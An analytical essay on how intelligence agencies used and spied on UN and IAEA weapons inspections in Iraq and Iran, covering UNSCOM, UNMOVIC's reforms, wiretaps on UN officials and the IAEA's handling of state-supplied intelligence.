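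A neutral inspection body could solve the problem by looking everywhere and telling the other side only whether the inspected state is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the body to keep what it learns secret, and they cite the reported American penetration of UNSCOM as an example of what destroys that trust. Better inspection methods can also help. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, including the use of a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones.

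A weakness of the theory as an account of Iraq is that it assumes the American government would have rewarded Iraq for disarming if it could be sure Iraq had done so. If Washington wanted Saddam gone whatever he did, as Albright's speech suggested, even perfectly secure inspections would not have produced a deal.

### An illustrative calculation

A much simpler inequality shows how spying can lead a state to refuse inspection. Suppose the state accepts inspection only if B > p × L, where B is the benefit of accepting instead of refusing, p is the chance that information from the inspection leaks to an enemy, and L is the loss if it does. The figures below are invented.

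Suppose inspection would bring a state $10 billion in sanctions relief, but a leak would cost it $50 billion. If the state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a leak, its expected loss is $5 billion, so it accepts inspection. Then a newspaper reveals that some of the inspectors work for the enemy's intelligence service. The state now puts the chance at 30 per cent, which raises its expected loss to $15 billion, so it refuses, although its weapons programme has not changed. The tipping point is 20 per cent, the $10 billion benefit divided by the $50 billion loss.

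| | B | p | L | p × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | $10bn | 10% | $50bn | $5bn | Accept |
| After the disclosure | $10bn | 30% | $50bn | $15bn | Refuse |
| No disclosure, but only a 40% chance of sanctions relief | $4bn | 10% | $50bn | $5bn | Refuse |

The last row shows why it's hard to separate Koblentz's explanation from Pauly's. A state that doubts it will get sanctions relief will refuse even if it thinks the risk of spying is low. By 1998 Saddam had reason to think the benefit was small and the risk was high, and either belief alone could have led him to refuse.

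The formula leaves out the other side, which has to decide whether the inspections would convince it and whether to exploit what they reveal. It also treats p and L as fixed, when both depend on where inspectors go. A leak from a fertiliser plant, for example, does far less damage than one from a palace. The formula also omits the additional reason to refuse that a state has if it really is hiding weapons. And a dictator who expects a leak to get him killed may not weigh it against money at all.

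Iraq's obstruction also depended on what it expected to happen if it refused inspectors. Duelfer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal that Saddam had learned early on that delaying inspectors for an hour or two would bring nothing worse than continued sanctions and very limited air strikes. By late 2002 he faced the threat of invasion, and he let inspectors into his palaces.

### What would have happened without the spying

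Iraq told some of its worst lies in 1991, years before UNSCOM began to intercept radio calls. It had real weapons programmes to hide and expected the inspections to be short. Keeping every intelligence officer out of UNSCOM would not have removed these reasons to lie, and might have left the inspectors with fewer leads.

The spying probably contributed to Iraq's obstruction between 1996 and 1998, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the wider American effort to overthrow Saddam. If Washington had supported the coup plotters but kept its spies out of UNSCOM, Saddam could not have known that the inspectors weren't spying, and he would still have worried about letting foreigners, some of them American, walk around his palaces. He might have worried less if his agents had found fewer signs of American spying, but they could still have discovered UNSCOM's own cooperation with Israel.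 In February 1998 Kofi Annan and Iraq agreed on special rules for visits to presidential sites, and tension eased for several months. This suggests that the two sides could have settled the dispute over palaces without fully trusting each other.

The crisis returned that summer over the nerve agent VX and an old air force document. American influence may have mattered here beyond the spying, because French and Swiss laboratories could not confirm the American finding of VX, and Iraqi leaders concluded that Washington and UNSCOM were working together to prolong sanctions. Al-Sa'adi said that this was when they lost faith in UNSCOM. Iraq might have found a more independent body harder to dismiss, but it had insisted that it never filled any weapon with VX and had strong reason to reject the result. Because sanctions relief was no closer, Iraq would probably have stopped cooperating in 1998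 or soon afterwards anyway.

The newspaper stories of January 1999 cannot have caused Iraq's break with UNSCOM, because they came after it. Iraq's vice president had already called UNSCOM a "commission of spies" on 19 December. The stories may have made it easier for Iraq to keep inspectors out for nearly four more years, but Aziz said the reason was that inspectors on top of sanctions had been too much to bear.

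The memory of UNSCOM affected how Iraq treated the inspectors who arrived in 2002. According to the Survey Group, Iraqi intelligence believed UNSCOM's inspectors had gathered intelligence, was determined to stop the new ones from doing the same, and assigned as many as five minders to a single inspector. But Iraq let the inspectors in and took care not to seem obstructive. This is the clearest evidence that past spying changed Iraq's behaviour, and the change was fairly small.

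Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. That seems too strong, because by 2002 President Bush had told an interviewer that Saddam had to go, and Pauly doubts that anything Iraq did could have prevented the invasion. The spying contributed to the war more indirectly, by giving Iraq a reason to obstruct inspectors other than hiding weapons. Some American analysts noticed in the 1990s that Saddam might be protecting himself, but senior officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons. According to TIME's summary, the CIA later explained its mistake by saying it had believed Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before.

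## UNMOVIC's reforms and the wiretaps on UN and IAEA chiefs

UNSCOM's inspectors and the IAEA's team left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before the American and British bombing, and UNSCOM never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors would work for the UN instead of their own governments. This dealt fairly well with spies on inspection teams, but it did nothing to stop governments from tapping the phones of the people in charge.

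### How UNSCOM ended

The bombing angered Russia, China and France, and Russia wanted the Council to abolish UNSCOM. Council members were already criticizing Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, before newspapers reported any spying, according to the Arms Control Association. On 30 January 1999 the Council asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to lead a panel on how to restart the inspections.

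The panel was not hostile to UNSCOM, since by Springer's count 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. They included Charles Duelfer, who had been allowed to see the NSA's transcripts, and Nikita Smidovich, who had gone to Israel with Ritter. The panel finished its first session on 27 February, three days before the Washington Post reported the hidden antennas, and met again on 22 March.

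In *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, Amorim (1999) reported the panel's view that most of Iraq's banned weapons were gone and that inspectors could look for the rest as part of stricter long-term monitoring. The panel wanted the UN to employ inspectors directly wherever it could and to rely less on experts whom governments supplied for free. It also wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors, and monitoring to serve only the Council's purposes. It wrote of a "renovated UNSCOM" with "a clear United Nations identity" and did not propose abolishing the commission.

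The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, thought the panel was trying to please both sides by offering intrusive inspections to the Americans and British and a fresh start to China, France and Russia. The Council still took until 17 December to pass Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC. Eleven members voted for it, and China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained. In the debate, China's representative accused UNSCOM of misleading the Council and acting without its authorisation, and Russia's representative said that a repetition of the previous situation was unacceptable (United Nations, *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)*, 1999).

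Some experts blamed the spying for UNSCOM's end. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist, wrote in *Iraq* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2002) that UNSCOM's special relationship with Washington and its reported part in espionage had lost it the Council's support and "precipitated its demise". At an October 2002 press conference, published by the Arms Control Association as *Disarming Iraq*, Tucker said the disclosures had lost UNSCOM the public relations war. He also blamed Annan's special rules for palaces and Iraq's efforts to play the Council's permanent members off against one another.

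The order of events supports Tucker, since Iraq had already stopped UNSCOM's work when the first spying stories appeared. Still, the stories probably ended UNSCOM's chances of surviving in a reformed version, which the panel had hoped for even in late March. Iraq also rejected UNMOVIC and kept it out for almost three years, until the United States threatened to invade. This suggests that spying was not the main obstacle to new inspections.

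### Inspectors on the UN payroll

Resolution 1284 made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants, bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter to take no instructions from governments. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, became executive chairman in March 2000. Nissman (2000), in *Iraq Report*, quotes him as saying that UNSCOM's inspectors had remained under the control of their governments, or had at least felt loyal to them. Blix promised to immediately dismiss anyone at UNMOVIC who followed orders from their own government.

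The United Nations (2000) published Blix's organisational plan in April, and the Security Council approved it a week later (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 13 April 2000 from the President of the Security Council*, 2000). Under the plan, the UN would pay the staff and employ them on its own terms. UNMOVIC could use experts provided free of charge by governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. For rarer skills it would keep lists of outside specialists, train them in advance and give them UN contracts when it needed them.

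About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left. The rest could apply for jobs at UNMOVIC but had to compete with outsiders. Blix wanted some of the remaining staff for their knowledge of Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*.

UNMOVIC's money came from a small share of the proceeds from the oil that the UN allowed Iraq to sell, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*. It therefore did not have to ask Washington every six months to keep paying an inspector, as UNSCOM had done with Ritter.

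Everyone took courses in weapons technology and in Iraqi culture, including how to handle hostile encounters. The resolution also called for staff from as many parts of the world as possible, but Blix admitted that some regions, notably Africa, had few weapons experts. When inspections began in November 2002, UNMOVIC had 30 American inspectors, more than from any other country, according to a comment published by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

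The plan also gave UNMOVIC its own technical division to install and maintain all its equipment. Under this rule, American technicians could not have fitted antennas into a relay tower while supposedly maintaining the cameras. The rule offered less protection against a supplier hiding something in a device before delivery, because UNMOVIC still expected governments to help it obtain some equipment.

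The outside specialists were another weak point because they went back to their usual employers. Under their UN contracts, Blix could dismiss anyone who reported to a government, but he couldn't prevent private conversations afterwards.

### Blix's one-way rule

In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, Blix said he had the impression that intelligence had entered UNSCOM through many channels and that different groups had dealt with it. At UNMOVIC it could enter only through him or the head of a small office for outside information. He had used a similar system at the IAEA.

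A government that believed Iraq was hiding documents in a certain house would tell one of these two men. The head of the office would judge whether the report was credible, with help from a biologist or a chemist if necessary. UNMOVIC would then ask the government whether it could act on the report without endangering the source. If the government agreed, Blix would tell the few people who had to plan the inspection. The government would get no secret information about Iraq in exchange.

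The rule still allowed UNMOVIC to ask a government to clarify a report and to tell it which subjects were of interest. A government could learn something from these exchanges, as the United States had from UNSCOM's requests for U-2 flights. But Blix ruled out trading intelligence, and he said UNMOVIC had no business looking for Saddam Hussein or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns.

Very few people at UNMOVIC read the secret material, a drawback shared by the NSA's arrangement with UNSCOM in 1998. But UNMOVIC kept what its inspectors collected, and its own analysts could study it.

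Blix chose James Corcoran, a former deputy head of Canada's security intelligence service, to run the office. This fitted Ekéus's advice, in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace papers, that the post should go to someone from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand because American agencies trusted those countries' services. UNMOVIC had dropped UNSCOM's method of hiring inspectors but still needed someone whom Washington would trust with secrets.

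### What the inspectors received

Britain began sharing intelligence with the UN inspectors long before any were in Iraq. Its Secret Intelligence Service gave them about 170 reports between December 2000 and March 2003, according to a British parliamentary committee. Britain also supplied files on 19 sites.

Blix still wanted more intelligence from Western agencies, which he compared in December 2002 to librarians who would not lend out their books. In 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had indeed not told the UN about 21 of the 105 sites it had considered most suspicious.

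The leads that did arrive were mostly poor. One took inspectors to documents about laser uranium enrichment in an Iraqi scientist's home, but the IAEA decided that they didn't change its picture of Iraq's nuclear programme. Blix told the BBC in June 2003 that inspectors had found anything at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them.

Blix also questioned intelligence in public. On 5 February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented two satellite pictures to the Council and said they showed Iraq clearing chemical weapons from a site before an inspection. Nine days later Blix told the Council that the pictures had been taken several weeks apart, and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. An inspection body that depended on American staff and analysts might have found it harder to question American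 intelligence publicly.

UNMOVIC had also come to rely less on a single country for aerial images. That February, both American U-2s and French Mirages flew over Iraq for it.

### Did Iraq stop complaining?

Iraq kept calling the inspectors spies. In December 2002 its vice president accused them of working for the CIA and Israel's Mossad, and in January Saddam said much of their work was pure intelligence work. He complained that they were collecting the names of scientists and asking about ordinary military camps.

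Blix told the Council on 27 January that these allegations were far-fetched. He would not defend every question an inspector might have asked, but he said Iraq knew the questions did not serve intelligence purposes. Nobody has produced evidence of an operation inside UNMOVIC like the hidden antennas. That does not prove all its staff were loyal, and Blix said in November 2002 that he could not rule out spies on his team.

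Calling the inspectors spies gave Iraq a convenient excuse to refuse their requests to speak to scientists in private, whether or not it believed the charge. But after UNSCOM, some of its fear of spying was probably genuine. Susan Wright, a historian quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, pointed out that if Iraq did detect spying, it would have to either let the inspectors examine its defences for the Americans or resist and risk giving Washington a reason for war.

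Iraq's conduct improved much more than its language. By late February 2003 UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice, and Iraq had nearly always let the inspectors in promptly, according to an UNMOVIC report published by the Acronym Institute. Blix told the Council that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where the teams were going. The new staffing rules deserve little credit for Iraq's cooperation, because a large American army was gathering on its border. The rules may have helped keep the inspectors' destinations secret, but UNMOVIC's strict limits on who knew about an inspection probably mattered more.

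### Did independence cost too much?

The strongest critics thought Blix's reforms would produce a weak inspectorate. Caspar Weinberger, a former US defence secretary, wrote in March 2000 that Blix's appointment had sounded the "death knell" for inspections, largely because he would not let his teams force their way into sites. Weinberger objected more to Blix's caution than to his staff. Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment, worried that UNMOVIC would have to relearn what UNSCOM had learned in Iraq, and wanted it to make full use of people with experience there.

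Gallucci, UNSCOM's first deputy chairman, defended the use of experts from intelligence agencies much as Jacobs had. At the October 2002 press conference, he asked for "a certain amount of maturity about this". But the need for their skills doesn't show that their governments had to pay them while they inspected, since UNMOVIC could hire such experts away from governments or put them on temporary UN contracts.

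UNMOVIC's work on missiles suggests that it had enough expertise. Iraq's own declarations showed that its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests, beyond the 150-kilometre limit. UNMOVIC consulted missile specialists from several countries, concluded that the missile was banned, and supervised the destruction of 72 of them before the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. UNMOVIC had less success with interviews, as inspectors asked to see 54 scientists in private but interviewed only 14.

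Mathews objected to the one-way rule, arguing that intelligence agencies would not keep supplying information unless inspectors told them whether it was accurate and useful. Ekéus agreed, and wanted inspectors to show the government that had supplied a lead what they had done with it, including some of their own analysis, and to keep this exchange secret from every other government. He wrote that of the more than 30 governments that had given UNSCOM intelligence, fewer than five had done so regularly.

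Ekéus had a good point about feedback, but Blix's rule still let UNMOVIC tell Britain what happened at a site Britain had suggested. Sharing UNMOVIC's own analysis would have gone much further, giving a few governments a supply of information that other Council members did not have.

There is little sign that the rule made governments share less. Britain sent its reports despite getting no intelligence in return. The CIA withheld some sites, but its officers may have had other reasons, such as protecting their sources or doubting that the UN could keep a secret. UNSCOM had also struggled to get intelligence, even though it offered more in return. Nobody can say how much more UNMOVIC would have received if Blix had been willing to trade.

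The inspectors' findings have held up better than the intelligence behind the case for war. *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, an article from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describes that intelligence as unreliable scraps. Blix also suspected for some time that Iraq was still hiding something, but he refused to report suspicions as facts.

UNMOVIC's inspectors showed that a body of UN employees could search quickly and assess evidence well. But they had less than four months to look, and Iraq no longer had a large secret programme to find, as it had when UNSCOM started work in 1991. Their record therefore doesn't show whether they would have found a well-hidden nuclear programme without more help from spies.

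### Listening to the Security Council

While Blix's teams were searching Iraq, the United States was trying to find out how Security Council members would vote on a new resolution about war with Iraq, and what their negotiating positions and alliances were. On 2 March 2003 the British newspaper The Observer published a memo dated 31 January by Frank Koza, an NSA official. Koza described a "surge" of eavesdropping on delegations to the Council, including those of Angola, Chile and Pakistan, and asked for British help.

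Later events in Britain are strong evidence that the memo was real, though some Americans doubted it. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, admitted leaking it. The government charged her under the Official Secrets Act, then dropped the case in February 2004 by offering no evidence. The memo shows what the NSA planned, but not which conversations it recorded.

Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, then Mexico's ambassador to the UN, said that diplomats from six undecided countries met privately one evening to draft a compromise that would have given the inspectors more time. The next morning, before they had presented it, American diplomats phoned to say it was a bad idea. One of the six delegations could have told the Americans, so the call does not prove that anyone had bugged the room. But James Paul, who followed the UN for a research group for 19 years, told IPS (2013)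 that there were several private accounts of Americans bugging such meetings in 2002 and 2003.

Despite the eavesdropping, the United States and Britain gave up on the resolution in March and invaded without it. But if Aguilar Zinser was right, the eavesdropping helped the Americans block an attempt to keep the inspections going. No contract that UNMOVIC gave its inspectors could have prevented such spying.

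### Annan's office

On 26 February 2004, the day after the case against Gun collapsed, Clare Short said on BBC radio that British agents had spied on Kofi Annan's office. Short, who had resigned from the cabinet over Iraq in May 2003, said she had read transcripts of his conversations and recalled thinking while she talked to him that "there will be a transcript of this". Tony Blair, the prime minister, called her irresponsible but did not explicitly deny her claim.

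Within days Short became less certain. She told a television interviewer that the transcripts might have been about Africa, not Iraq, and that the Americans might have recorded them and passed them to Britain. Her account is still good evidence that someone was listening to Annan, because she had seen the transcripts as a minister, but it is weak evidence that Britain bugged his office to learn about Iraq. IPS later reported that stronger claim as fact.

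According to IPS, Annan was furious that someone had compromised his talks with world leaders. The UN considers such spying illegal under several treaties, including a 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities, but it had no way to punish a permanent member of the Security Council. In 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to new reports that the NSA had spied on the UN, a UN spokesman said the matter was one for individual member states.

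### Blix and ElBaradei

Blix told The Guardian in February 2004 that he suspected someone had bugged his office and his home in New York. He had no proof, and security staff had searched for devices and found none. His best evidence was a visit from John Wolf, an American assistant secretary of state, about two weeks before the war. Wolf showed him photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb, and would not say how he had got them. Blix believed the photographs could only have come from inside UNMOVIC.

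Blix thought a member of his staff might have given the pictures to the Americans, or someone might have broken into UNMOVIC's secure fax. The new contracts were supposed to prevent staff leaks, so they had failed if the first explanation was right, but they could not have stopped someone from breaking into the fax. Either way, Washington had obtained UNMOVIC's evidence and was using it to press Blix for a tougher report.

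Australian journalists reported in 2004 that the United States and Britain had tapped Blix's and Annan's telephones and shared transcripts with Australia. Their sources were anonymous, and neither government confirmed the story. Richard Butler said that he too had been a target when he led UNSCOM, and named the United States, Britain, France and Russia. He held sensitive conversations in a noisy café or on walks in Central Park. His claim is the best evidence so far on whether France and Russia also spied on inspectors, though it concerns his telephone and office, not the French and Russian experts on his teams.

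The evidence is more specific for Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who succeeded Blix at the IAEA. On 12 December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepts of his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats. Three American officials told the paper that the administration was searching the intercepts for material that would help remove him. He was seeking a third term, and the administration thought he had been too sceptical about Iraq's weapons and was too soft on Iran.

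The officials said the calls revealed no misconduct. Some thought they showed ElBaradei helping Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others heard only routine calls by someone trying to negotiate. It is unclear whose line the Americans had tapped. They might have been monitoring the Iranian diplomats, a normal target for the NSA, and recorded ElBaradei when he called. That would make the recordings less surprising, but it would not excuse using them against the head of an agency to which the United States belonged.

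The campaign against ElBaradei failed. Washington found no other candidate with enough support and dropped its opposition, and the IAEA's Board reappointed him in June 2005. That October he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize. After the Post's story, an IAEA spokesman had said the agency always assumed such eavesdropping went on. If Iran assumed the same, it would have expected Washington to hear anything it told ElBaradei by telephone, which would have made it harder for him to settle a dispute privately.

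## Intelligence that states give to the IAEA

While American officials were examining ElBaradei's telephone calls, their government was giving his agency intelligence. The United States has shared more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country has, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a book review in Ethics & International Affairs. A government that supplies intelligence can influence an inspection without a spy on the team, by choosing what to tell the inspectors and when.

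### Why the agency wanted outside help

Mark Hibbs, a safeguards specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, recounts in *Intel Inside* (2012) that after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA learned that Egypt, Iran, Syria and both Koreas had also concealed nuclear work. He says the agency gradually focused less on routine inspections and more on looking for hidden activities, for which it needed information from outsiders. Most of this information was public, but some came from intelligence services.

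The agency calls its current method the "state-level concept", under which it considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of plant by plant. It told its Board in the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that it had tailor-made plans for 53 states. It insisted that it was claiming no new powers and that checking nuclear material on site would remain the core of its work. *ESARDA contributions to IAEA's State Level Concept*, a paper on European safeguards research, likewise treats third-party information as a supplement to states' declarations and the agency's own inspections. Such information is probably a supplement for most countries in most years, but when a country may have a secret plant, one tip can matter more than all the routine data, because without it inspectors have no reason to visit the site.

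### How a tip reaches the agency

In a December 2015 assessment for SIPRI, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who had both worked at the IAEA, described how governments give the agency intelligence. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, quotes the assessment in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. A government usually gives papers or computer files to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of the safeguards department, but it may instead hold a closed briefing in its embassy. The agency has no established procedure for showing the material to the accused state or to the Board of Governors.

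IAEA staff have to decide whether to believe the intelligence a state gives them. If they doubt a public database, they can ask the people who run it, but a government may degrade a photograph before handing it over, presumably to hide how good its cameras are. Hibbs notes that this makes the picture harder to authenticate. The agency can compare a tip with the accused state's own records, commercial satellite pictures and reports from other governments. The best check is a visit to the site, because inspectors can take dust samples that may show whether anyone handled uranium there.

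### The forged papers from Niger

The IAEA's most famous rejection of bad intelligence came just before the invasion of Iraq. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. Papers that Italian military intelligence had passed to the CIA seemed to record an Iraqi attempt to buy yellowcake from Niger.

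IAEA officials reportedly took only hours to recognise the documents as fakes. The forger had got dates wrong and misnamed Nigerien officials. The agency also compared the format, contents and signatures with those of letters from Niger's government, and outside experts agreed with its conclusion. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the United States went to war, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

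ElBaradei had not ruled out every possible Iraqi approach to Niger. Britain said it had separate intelligence, and an official British review later called its claim well-founded. An IAEA spokesman replied in 2004 that the agency had received no information that appeared to come from any source other than the forged papers.

The episode is good evidence that the agency would contradict its most powerful member, but weaker evidence that it could catch a competent forger, because these forgeries were crude and the agency could compare them with real letters from Niger. When it received documents about secret weapons work in Iran, it had no such letters to compare them with.

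### The disclosure dilemma

Governments often have good reasons to keep intelligence to themselves. Carnegie and Carson recount in *Secrets in Global Governance* that after Germany released aerial photographs of mass graves in Bosnia, Serb forces returned and destroyed them. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but they kept quiet.

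Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, two American political scientists, call this problem the "disclosure dilemma". A government that exposes a rival's cheating gains an "incrimination benefit", because other countries may help to stop or punish it. But the government also faces an "adaptation cost" if the rival works out how it was caught and moves its equipment underground, changes its telephones or arrests an informant.

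If a state leaves out the revealing details, other countries can't test its accusation, and they know it has an interest in the outcome. Showing everything to a few close allies protects the source better than sharing it widely, but may not win enough votes. Carnegie and Carson give the example of an American government that would trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a suspected nuclear programme but also needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

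An international body can let governments use intelligence without making it public. It can keep the evidence secret, check it and announce only its conclusions. It can also send inspectors to the place a tip mentions and publish what they find. Governments must believe that the body keeps secrets well and that its experts are unbiased, but its secrecy doesn't have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. The protections were still worthwhile because they kept everyone else out. In Carnegie and Carson's theory, a government shares what it knows once the benefit of incriminating a violator exceeds the remaining harm from violators learning to avoid detection.

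Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on the IAEA in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). They collected new data on the intelligence governments had given the agency and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation, comparing the periods before and after the agency began protecting intelligence better. They found that stronger protection led governments to share more intelligence and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

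The first finding is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to isolate the effect of secrecy. In the early 1990s the agency also became willing to act on intelligence about undeclared sites, and few governments would risk a source if they expected the agency to ignore the information. Carnegie and Carson think the end of the Cold War made the reform politically possible, but it may also have made Washington more willing to work through international bodies, however well they kept secrets. The discovery of Iraq's programme gave governments another reason to share more. Carnegie and Carson control for many other influences, but because the agency changed in several ways at once, they cannot compare it with an IAEA that welcomed intelligence but protected it badly.

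Governments share intelligence with the IAEA in secret, so researchers can count only the cases that became known. If the agency became more open about using intelligence, that count would rise even if governments shared no more than before.

The finding about facilities is even weaker, because a state that hides its plants better will have fewer suspected ones. A few countries also make up much of the record, and some of them stopped for reasons unrelated to the agency's secrecy. South Africa, for example, dismantled its bombs around 1990 as apartheid was ending. Better protection probably encourages some governments to share intelligence, but this evidence doesn't establish how much it reduces proliferation.

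### Why other members were uneasy

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that inspectors and intelligence services need each other. Intelligence services are better at finding the first signs of secret work, but only international inspectors can enter a foreign plant and ask to see its records, because states regard them as legitimate. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) acknowledges that sharing information is risky for both sides, but he considers it critical to checking arms control agreements and wants more of it.

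The obvious risk for an intelligence service is losing a source, while the IAEA risks losing its members' trust, which Hibbs considered a real danger in 2012. The IAEA's specialists had spent years redesigning safeguards without properly explaining the changes to member states. Russian diplomats had begun to call the new approach "intelligence-driven", fearing that bad information would give the United States and its allies a pretext for interfering in countries where Russia had interests. Iran's ambassador told the Board that Western countries wanted to use the approach to pry into the national security of developing countries.

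Late that year, officials from a country critical of Iran leaked to the Associated Press an Iranian document that appeared to contain calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. Hibbs believed that the agency had probably already seen the document and debated whether it was genuine. If so, even perfect secrecy at the agency would not have prevented the leak, because it came from a government that wanted to pressure Iran.

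In 2013 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, sent the Board a report on the state-level concept. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, described the response as "decidedly vitriolic", with some members even questioning measures dating from the early 1990s. In October 2014 Russia's representative, Grigory Berdennikov, proposed that the agency disclose the origin of any information it hadn't gathered through its own inspections, and defend that information in open discussion at the Board. This would have been fairer to accused states, but if Carnegie and Carson are right, it would also have led intelligence services to stop sharing their best material.

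### Iran and the weapons documents

From 2005 the agency received documents that appeared to describe Iranian research on nuclear weapons. Their origin is disputed. Jenkins cites a former German official's claim that German intelligence got them from a member of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exile group that wants to overthrow Iran's government. ElBaradei and some of his advisers at first doubted the documents. Jenkins adds that Iran never saw them in full and that nobody has satisfactorily explained some errors in them. He suspects that Western governments were tempted in 2007 to fabricate supporting evidence, because ElBaradei was close to settling the agency's other questions about Iran, but concedes there is no proof that they did.

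The agency grew more confident in the documents, and in November 2011, under Amano, it published a detailed account of the alleged weapons work, including work on detonators, high explosives and preparations for a nuclear test. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the agency's staff remembered the quarrel over Iraq and stressed that they had vetted the records thoroughly and used several sources where they could. Using several sources helps only if they are independent, and two intelligence services could appear to be separate sources even if both had bought the same papers from the same exile.

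The agency also wanted to visit a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. It based its request partly on secret information from a member state. The agency would not show this information even to Iran, as Butt (2013) complained in *Pretty in Pink*.

In December 2015 the agency issued what it called a final assessment. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, the assessment concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to nuclear weapons, then less coordinated work from 2003 to 2009. The agency found no credible signs of such work after 2009. The Board then closed the matter.

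### The archive and the uranium particles

In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive on Iran's nuclear weapons programme from a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA now has all of it, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* by Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), American analysts who want the IAEA's Board to refer Iran to the Security Council. In 2018 and 2019 the agency reviewed its information on Iran and began a new investigation centred on four places. The agency reported its conclusions on 31 May 2025.

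| Site | The agency's assessment | What its inspectors found | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | In 2003 Iran used uranium metal to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb | On a visit in 2004, a site too thoroughly cleared to sample | The city took the land for a road |
| Varamin | A small secret plant converted uranium until 2003 | Man-made uranium particles, after a visit in 2020 | A plant for extracting sodium sulphate; probable sabotage |
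| Marivan | In 2003 Iran tested the explosive part of a full-scale bomb design | Man-made uranium particles, after a visit in 2020 | Disposal of old munitions |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored nuclear material or equipment there from 2009 to 2018 | Man-made uranium particles, after a visit in 2019 | A store for industrial goods and scrap; probable sabotage |

The IAEA concluded that the first three sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It said it had no credible indications that Iran was running such a programme in 2025. It also reported that Iran had obtained some of the agency's confidential documents.

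### Iran's reply

Iran answered on 3 June in the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It objected mainly that the evidence came from Israel, a "staunch enemy" that had sabotaged Iran's facilities and killed its scientists. Iran argued that an impartial agency could not base its conclusions on such a source, and that many of the photographs and documents were unreliable or fake.

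The samples are a good answer to part of this. Israel had supplied information about where to look, but the agency's inspectors collected the dust themselves and found processed uranium at all three places where they could take useful samples. Someone inventing a weapons programme would have been very unlikely to pick three such places by chance.

Iran therefore had to explain how the uranium got there, and it blamed sabotage. It said it had shown traces of the sabotage to the agency's head of safeguards on 28 May, three days before the report came out, and offered to send more documents. Iran Daily's *Israel behind 'sabotage, contamination' in disputed sites* accused Israel outright. Israel's record of covert operations in Iran makes this conceivable, but the saboteurs would have had to contaminate several sites without Iran noticing for years. The agency also said that particles from Turquzabad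 matched some from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, where Iran had once made uranium metal, so the saboteurs would have needed matching uranium. Iran complained that it had never seen this comparison and said that the agency itself could not explain some particles enriched up to 18 per cent.

The samples cannot show what the uranium was for. At Marivan, the claim that Iran was testing a bomb design still depends heavily on documents and photographs, including pictures of neutron detectors. Iran says those pictures came from Israel and may not be genuine. At Lavisan-Shian, the inspectors had no samples. The agency had some evidence from its own accounting, because it couldn't trace all the uranium from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. Iran denied that anything was missing and pointed out that the material there had been under the agency's seal. The evidence that Iran had undeclared uranium is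 therefore much stronger than the physical evidence for any particular weapons test.

Iran also argued that the Board had closed these questions in 2015. This is unconvincing, because the Board hadn't seen the archive then, and closing an inquiry doesn't release a state from its duty to declare its nuclear material. Iran's claim that inspectors came 493 times in 2024 doesn't help its case much either, because those were mostly routine visits to declared facilities, which could not have revealed a secret facility.

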